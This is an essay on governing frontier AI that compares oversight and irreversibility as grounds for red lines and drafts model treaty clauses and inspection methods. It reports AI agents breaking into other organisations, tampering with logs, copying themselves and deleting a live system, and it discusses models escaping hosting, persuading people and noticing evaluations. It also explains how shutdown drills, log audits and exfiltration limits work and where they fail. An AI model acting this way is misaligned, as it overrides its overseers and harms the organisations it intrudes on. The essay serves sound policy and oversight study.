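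At some point nobody may be able to follow the work. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People would then be approving each step because they trusted the system, and oversight would have ended even though they had signed off on every step.

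A company could check whether it has reached that point. If reviewers have approved 500 proposals in a row, the proposals may all have been good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. The company could find out which by including a few proposals that experts know are flawed, as in the test for people who review life-or-death recommendations. This works only while some human expert can still recognise a flawed proposal.

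### A sequence that nobody can reverse

The irreversibility ground concerns whether people can still undo a step, regardless of how well they understood it. After any single step, they usually can, because the developer still has the previous model and can return to using it in an afternoon.

Going back becomes harder as changes accumulate, so a year of changes may be irreversible in practice even though no single day's changes are. Suppose Anthropic now adds eight times as much code a day as its staff used to write, and they can carefully read only twice as much as they used to write. They would need four days to read one day's code, which is tedious but possible, and four years to read a year's code. The company could instead restore the code it had a year ago, but it would lose everything it had built since, which on METR's estimate would have taken about two years at the old pace.

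Other things people would need to go back can also disappear gradually. Researchers get out of practice at working without AI, and new ones never learn how. Customers build their businesses on the latest models. Anyone who assesses each step separately will correctly find that it can be undone. No single decision will then reflect the quasi-option value of waiting, even if the sequence as a whole leaves people with no choice.

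Flaws in the models can accumulate in the same way. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has warned that if AI systems build their own successors, occasional misalignment could get worse with each generation, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Suppose a model misbehaves seriously in 0.1 percent of tasks and the rate doubles with each generation. A reviewer who compares the second model with the first sees an increase of only 0.1 percentage points, but after eight doublings the rate is about 26 percent. Reviewers would notice the trend much earlier if they compared every model with a fixed standard rather than with its predecessor.

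Anthropic has tried to mark one important point in advance by including a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

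People may not recognise a point of no return until well after they have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By the time the review came out on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two more models, judging by the dates in The Indian Express. A warning threshold is not a point of no return, so the delay may have done no harm. But there is little reason to expect people to recognise a point of no return any sooner.

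A supporter of the irreversibility ground should therefore draw the line well before the danger and base it on something people can check. For example, a rule could require a company to show periodically that it can still do its research without its newest models, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

### Gradual disempowerment

The same thing could happen to a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system escapes and no group of systems plans to take over.

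The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does this work more cheaply, the state no longer depends on people and loses that incentive. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens.

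Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human workers loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area also weaken people's defences in others. Voters might pass laws to protect human jobs, but companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can use that money to influence laws and public opinion.

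They call the result "effectively irreversible" because people would need the influence they had lost to reverse it. A strike, for example, achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work. Yet an employer, a customer or a legislature would have approved each step.

In one future that Anthropic has described, this could happen while humans remain in charge of the AI. People would still set the direction of research, but companies of 100 could do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even if the 100 oversaw their systems very well, the company would no longer need the cooperation of the other 99,900.

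Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would be enough to prevent all this, and they seem right. A common reply is that if everyone had a capable and honest AI adviser, people would see what was happening and object. But people can know about a trend without being able to stop it. Every firm's adviser might warn that automation will harm society in the long run, and every firm might automate anyway because its competitors will.

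Another reply is that people without jobs can still have power. Pensioners do no paid work, but democracies treat them fairly well because they vote and own property. This is a serious objection to the claim that influence depends on labour. But the officials who count their votes and the judges who protect their savings are human, and could refuse to obey a government that ignored both. Nobody knows whether votes and property would still protect people if AI systems did those jobs too.

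Slow change also gives people time to respond. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has observed that even self-improving AI could not make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. This limit is less reassuring if AI changes quickly between elections. If four new models came out each year, voters with a four-year election cycle would see 16 before they could replace their government.

Kulveit and colleagues make a better case that people could lose influence than that they could never recover it. The second claim rests on an unprecedented situation in which almost nobody's labour is needed. It is still a reason to keep human officials in positions where they could refuse an order, but it is a poor basis for a red line on AI behaviour, because the systems do nothing wrong and no particular act starts the loss of influence. On the oversight ground, the main objection is the republican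 one that people would end up living under institutions they could no longer change.

### Waiting as a way to learn

Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for slower progress rather than a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

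This treats delay as a way to get information, so its value depends on what people learn. Some delays have been useful. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports Amodei saying that the delay helped the company move staff to security work, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Fixing those problems makes a theft or an escape less likely but does not show whether the next model will be safe.

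Amodei made a more specific proposal in a second essay on 30 November, which VandeHei and Allen reported two days later. Congress would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research.

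The earlier example shows how the length of the wait matters. In that example, the first model takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Wait after each new model | Third model ready after | Tenth model ready after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 27 months |
| 14 days | 16 months | 31 months |
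| 60 days | 19 months | 45 months |
| 90 days | 21 months | 53 months |

A fixed wait between models slows development most when progress is fastest. Without one, the company builds the tenth model in about 24 days, so people have only that long to study the ninth. A 90-day wait almost doubles the total time to reach the tenth model but adds only about 40 percent to the total time to reach the third. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

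Past investigations suggest that 14 days is too short. METR needed 11 weeks for its assessment, although it was studying a whole research programme rather than one model. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, and the earliest of these incidents went undiscovered for at least 12 weeks. A 60-day wait would have ended before anyone noticed it, and a 90-day wait would have left reviewers a few days at most to act.

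### Objections to the wait

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a fair objection to the audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators that Amodei also wants, if the law applied them to everyone. It is less convincing against the waiting period. A firm that adapts an existing model for an insurance company is not training a frontier model, so it would not have to wait. The waiting period would mostly slow down the leading developer and give its rivals time to catch up.

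According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Defenders of the republican argument should share this concern, but they usually propose letting courts and voters overrule the regulator rather than leaving the power with companies.

A wait that a company imposes on itself is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. That exemption could be large, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. Outside evaluators could help, but METR's experience suggests the public might not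 learn what they find.

Delay has drawbacks too. People would wait longer for whatever good the next model might do, and a country that waited alone could lose its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If all American work stopped for 90 days after each model while Chinese developers carried on, two to four waits would use up that lead. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build more powerful AI first. President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed even the slowdown Amodei proposed in September.

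Others think the plan is too weak. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would realise if it could not. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question matters because Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a reason only against pausing alone.

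A wait also doesn't by itself keep steps from adding up. After ten waits, people may know more about each of the ten steps they approved but be just as unable to go back. The wait protects them only if somebody can refuse the step when it ends. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or a release, and he would let the agency extend the wait. But an agency that reviewed one model at a time could still approve all ten, so it would also have to consider how far the company had come since the first.

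## What each reason would make a treaty say

An agency would need a treaty to give it the power to refuse a training run in any country. Governments have not agreed on one, but in the autumn of 2026 some signed two declarations about keeping AI under control. Both rely on the oversight ground.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

The office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

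| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Main words about control | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" |
| Words about irreversibility | None | None |
| Governments that signed | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the president of the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
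| Companies that signed | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Notable absences | The United States, China, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom | The United States, China, Google, Meta |

Governments have published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration. The table follows the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that those three countries took part in the meeting but named only six governments as signatories, so the Dutch list may combine participants with signatories. The French and Dutch versions of the text also include verification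 among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

Neither declaration binds anyone. The Call for Control asks companies to accept independent testing and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The Paris signatories make commitments, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) says the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the red lines campaign, says the declaration lacks a means of enforcement.

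The shutdown promise is the most specific part of the Paris Call. It covers training and internal use as well as public products, so it would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they ran on OpenAI's own computers. But it extends only to operations within the developer's control, so it no longer applies once someone steals the weights, a system copies itself to an outside server, or the developer publishes the model. Developers could hardly promise more, since nobody can guarantee to stop a model on a computer they can't reach. A treaty meant to deal with those cases would have to prevent copies from reaching such computers.

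The developers acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from open models, and add that efforts to address this should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. They do not promise to withhold any model.

### No binding red line so far

By early December 2026 neither declaration had led to a binding international red line. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to the European market and does not forbid self-replication.

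The closest thing to a treaty negotiation concerned weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks took place under a weapons convention that decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States had suggested discussing optional guidelines for five years, and that the compromise leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

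Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told KPBS that letting an algorithm decide whom to kill crosses a "moral red line", and that better technology could not fix the problem. This objection did not persuade the governments building such weapons. It rests purely on the oversight ground, because it would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

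### Four model clauses

These four clauses illustrate what each ground would require. No government has proposed any of them.

- *Oversight clause.* No AI system may copy itself, improve itself, gain access to further computers or conceal its actions, unless accountable people have approved the act, understand it and can stop it in time.
- *Irreversibility clause.* No one may build, release or use an AI system in a way that could do severe, widespread and lasting harm, unless they have first shown that they can reverse the step before the harm occurs.
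- *Narrow clause.* This treaty forbids only conduct that would breach both the oversight clause and the irreversibility clause.
- *Wide clause.* This treaty forbids any conduct that would breach either the oversight clause or the irreversibility clause.

The oversight clause lists particular acts so that not every software fault violates the treaty. The Amazon agent that deleted a live system made a serious mistake, but it did none of the four things on the list. The irreversibility clause applies to the actions of people and companies as well as AI systems, because some of the steps it has to cover are human decisions.

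Drafters could easily confuse the narrow clause with the wide one. A rule that developers may proceed only if they keep oversight *and* can reverse the step is the wide clause, because failing either condition breaches it, but the "and" makes it sound like the narrow clause.

The table applies the clauses to cases from the four-case grid. "Misses" means a clause permits something that did or could do grave harm.

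| Case | Oversight clause | Irreversibility clause | Narrow clause | Wide clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Oversight kept, outcome recoverable:* a supervised system makes a mistake and staff correct it | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| *Oversight lost, outcome recoverable:* a system copies itself without approval to a machine its developer can wipe | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
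| The Medicare breach | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| The Hugging Face breach | Forbids | Disputed | Disputed | Forbids |
| *Oversight kept, outcome unrecoverable:* a company knowingly publishes a model that can help make biological weapons | Misses | Forbids | Misses | Forbids |
| An obedient system helps its user design a pathogen | Misses | Forbids | Misses | Forbids |
| Informed reviewers approve a year of self-improvement that nobody can undo | Misses | Disputed | Misses | Disputed |
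| The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| *Oversight lost, outcome unrecoverable:* a dangerous system copies itself across the internet and nobody can recall it | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Gradual disempowerment | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The Hugging Face breach is disputed because the irreversibility clause concerns what could have happened. OpenAI could argue that it was always able to switch off its own computers. An inspector could answer that the company did not know its agents were inside another firm, so it had not shown that it could reverse the problem. Approved self-improvement is disputed because the answer depends on whether the inspector assesses each step separately or the whole year together.

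No clause covers the shooting down of Iran Air 655. The oversight clause does not list firing a missile, and 290 deaths are severe and permanent but not widespread enough for a treaty about society-wide disasters. Removing "widespread" would make the treaty cover this case, along with most uses of AI in war. Gradual disempowerment is also not covered, because no single firm's decision to automate could cause the harm.

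The narrow clause misses as many cases as the oversight clause and also permits most of the contained escapes. It still matters because campaigners sometimes use the phrase "irreversible loss of human control", and a treaty that banned only that would contain the narrow clause. It would also be the easiest clause for a reluctant government to sign. An accused developer could defend itself by showing either that somebody had approved the act or that somebody could have reversed it.

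### Checking whether people kept oversight

Under the oversight clause, an inspector would ask for records of what people had authorised, logs of what the system did, and proof that staff can stop it.

An authorisation record should state who approved an act, what the approval covered and when it expired. An inspector can then check entries in the log for matching approvals, without needing to know whether the acts were dangerous. Suppose a company logs a million acts of copying in a year, and one in a thousand lacked approval. If the inspector checks 3,000 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

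The calculation assumes that the log is complete. The agents at Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs, so a treaty would need records that neither the developer nor its systems could alter. In December 2025, 76 experts discussed how to do this at a meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that they suggested making the companies that supply computing power keep logs of large AI workloads. They also suggested cryptographic commitments, in which a developer documents in advance what its system can do and what limits apply to it. For example, the developer could publish a short digital fingerprint of the document. Any later change to the document would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer could not secretly widen an approval after an incident.

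A shutdown test is simpler. The inspector arrives unannounced, picks a running system and times how long staff take to stop it on every machine. *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion article in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, argues that stopping a model requires a person with the authority to order it and technicians who can carry it out, following a procedure they have tested. The Paris signatories have already promised a shutdown mechanism, so a test would only show whether it works. A drill might have revealed in advance how slowly OpenAI's staff would stop their training run in September.

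Written records are weakest as evidence of whether the people who approved an act understood it. The London participants expected governments and companies to cite national security in claiming that superficial human oversight was enough. An inspector would therefore need to check whether reviewers catch planted errors, as well as read their signatures. An AI's awareness that it is being evaluated is less of a problem for logs than for safety tests, because logs record its conduct in normal use.

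### Proving that a step can be undone

The irreversibility clause requires the developer to prove something about the future. The best available proof is that the developer knows where every copy of the model is and has practised recovering them.

Custody of the weights resembles the control of nuclear material, except that an inventory would not reveal a theft. Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium a plant received with what it still holds or has shipped, and a shortfall suggests that some is missing. A developer could keep a similar register of every stored copy of the weights, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the register would still balance. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what leaves the building.

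The size of a leading model helps because it can make the model slow to copy. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only outside connection carries at most ten megabits per second, sending a full copy takes more than nine days. That gives staff time to notice, provided nobody can walk out with a disk and there is no other connection. The London participants warned that capable models might find hidden routes out of their hosting environment or persuade people to act for them.

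A rehearsed recall tests what happens if custody fails. An inspector could hide copies of a harmless model on computers in several countries and ask the developer's team to find and delete them. If the inspector hid 20 copies, finding them all would be limited evidence of reliability, because a team that misses one in seven on average would still do so about 5 percent of the time. To show with similar confidence that it misses no more than one in 100, the team would have to find about 300 without a failure. A real recall could also be harder than the test, because a capable system might move or disguise itself.

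Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, could never pass a recall test. Whether the clause applied would then depend on whether the model could do severe, widespread and lasting harm, and an inspector could only forecast that from tests of the model's abilities.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) say that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". This claim is more plausible for approvals and shutdown drills than for recoverability. An inspector can confirm that a developer has secured its weights and practised a recall, but not that the next recall will succeed.

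### False alarms and the moment to act

Suppose that AI systems commit 1,000 unapproved acts in a year, ten of which could have led to severe and lasting harm. Under the oversight clause, inspectors would treat all 1,000 as violations. Under the irreversibility clause, experts would have to judge which acts were dangerous. If they recognise nine of the ten dangerous acts but misjudge 5 percent of the harmless ones, they will flag about 59 acts, about 50 of them harmless, and miss one dangerous act.

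A supporter of the irreversibility ground would call 990 of the alarms under the oversight clause false as well, but a supporter of the oversight ground would disagree, because the acts that set them off all went beyond what people had authorised. If inspectors treated a thousand harmless breaches as seriously as treaty violations deserve, governments would soon lose patience. Governments could avoid this by scaling the penalty to the danger while keeping the prohibition absolute.

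The clauses would also apply at different times. An unapproved act breaches an oversight clause as soon as it happens, so inspectors can respond while the consequences are still small. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under an oversight clause with a duty to report, that sighting would have been enough to trigger an inspection. But this only helps if somebody notices the act promptly, which Anthropic failed to do.

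The irreversibility clause has to take effect before a developer takes the irreversible step. In practice it would be a licensing system, under which a developer applies for permission and waits for an answer. Licensing can prevent a disaster that no penalty could repair, but it also delays every harmless product in the same category. If a regulator takes 60 days over each of 100 applications and 99 of the products are safe, the public waits longer for 99 useful products to avoid one harmful one. That delay might be well worthwhile for models that can design pathogens but not for models that diagnose crop diseases.

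A treaty based on the wide clause would therefore work better with two articles than with one. The article on oversight could prohibit the listed acts outright and rely on inspection. The article on irreversibility could require a licence for a short list of steps, such as publishing the weights of a model with specified dangerous abilities or running a self-copying system outside registered data centres. Two articles would require more inspectors and create two sets of rules to argue about, so fewer governments would probably be willing to sign.

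### Whose approval counts

The oversight clause refers to "accountable people", and governments would disagree about who they are. A developer would name its own managers, while a regulator would want to give the approval itself. A defence ministry would say its officers answer to the government and need nobody else's permission. Any of them might qualify under the clause as drafted, so the treaty would need a schedule that assigns each kind of act to a kind of approver, from a laboratory's own engineers to a public regulator.

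The schedule would not settle disputes between countries. If an American regulator approved a system that could affect Kenya, Kenyans would have had no say, and the republican argument for oversight would apply to them as much as to Americans. An international body could approve such systems instead, but many governments would see that as surrendering sovereignty. A more modest solution is to let each government approve steps whose effects will stay within its borders and require consultation for the rest, but few of the steps that matter most would have only domestic effects.

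### How irreversible is irreversible

Existing law offers two models for the dispute about reversibility. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists characteristics that help to identify a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market or society. One characteristic is that the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, which includes changes that people could remedy only with extraordinary effort, resources or time. The others are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities or number of users, develops faster than anyone can respond, sets off further harms, or lets a few people do damage out of proportion to their numbers.

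The Code thus uses both grounds, but for different purposes. It names loss of control as a kind of risk, defined by what humans can no longer do, and treats difficulty of reversal as a reason to take any kind of risk more seriously. Difficulty of reversal is easier to agree on as one factor among several than as a threshold, because nobody has to decide exactly when a harm becomes irreversible. But a factor weighed with others cannot serve as a red line, because a developer could accept that a harm would be hard to reverse and still judge the risk acceptable on balance.

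Treaty drafters have set a threshold at least once. In 1977 governments began signing a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, such as changing the weather as a weapon. It covers techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators recorded that they took "widespread" to mean covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" to mean persisting for months or about a season, and "severe" to mean seriously disrupting or harming human life, economic resources or other assets.

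The definition of "long-lasting" is useful for an AI treaty because it requires much less than permanent damage. The negotiators chose a period that people could measure rather than trying to decide whether a damaged landscape could ever recover. An AI treaty could similarly treat a harm as lasting if the people responsible could not repair it within, say, six months. The limit would be arbitrary, like any deadline, but a court could apply it. It would also cover some harms that society could eventually repair at great expense.

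The word "or" matters too. Another 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forbids methods of warfare that would cause "widespread, long-term *and* severe" damage to the natural environment. The protocol requires all three conditions, and many of its negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades, so damage can easily meet the convention's test and fail the protocol's. The irreversibility clause above also uses "and", which excludes Flight 655 as well as trivial but permanent effects, such as a chatbot revealing one person's birthday.

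The environmental convention is a poor model for enforcement. It applies only to hostile use, whereas an AI system could escape without anyone intending harm. It has no permanent inspection body, and a government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto, as the United States and China do.

### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. The next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as open to "reasonable" rules, but "not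 if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

That condition is incompatible with a red line, which allows no exceptions for profitable violations. It is easier to reconcile with the irreversibility ground than with the oversight ground, because an argument from option value is also about protecting what is valuable. But Trump has also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. A president who believes this will see waiting as a way to lose. Some American politicians disagree. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling on Congress to pause advanced development and ban artificial superintelligence.

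Chinese officials speak more favourably about common rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and described the UN as the main channel for governing it (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Xi wants AI "always under human control", with laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems.

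These statements use the language of the oversight ground, but none commits China to a particular prohibition. "Human control" could mean control by the public or by the state, and the oversight clause would satisfy a government that wanted only state control. China's preference for the UN may help explain why it signed neither declaration, though it may simply not want limits that its main rival has refused.

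Few observers expect the two countries to accept binding limits soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, wrote in Foreign Affairs in December that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development. He proposes an international standards body modelled on those for global finance.

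The two governments did agree in September to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not made clear which incidents would qualify. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either side would convince the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

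The oversight ground gives the better definition for that purpose. A government that finds an intruding agent can usually establish within hours whether anyone authorised it to be there. Learning whether the damage is permanent could take months, and by then the other side might already have retaliated. A rule could require each country to report any AI system it finds acting without authority on the other's computers. The rule would forbid nothing, but both governments would have to keep the records that an inspector would need under the oversight clause.
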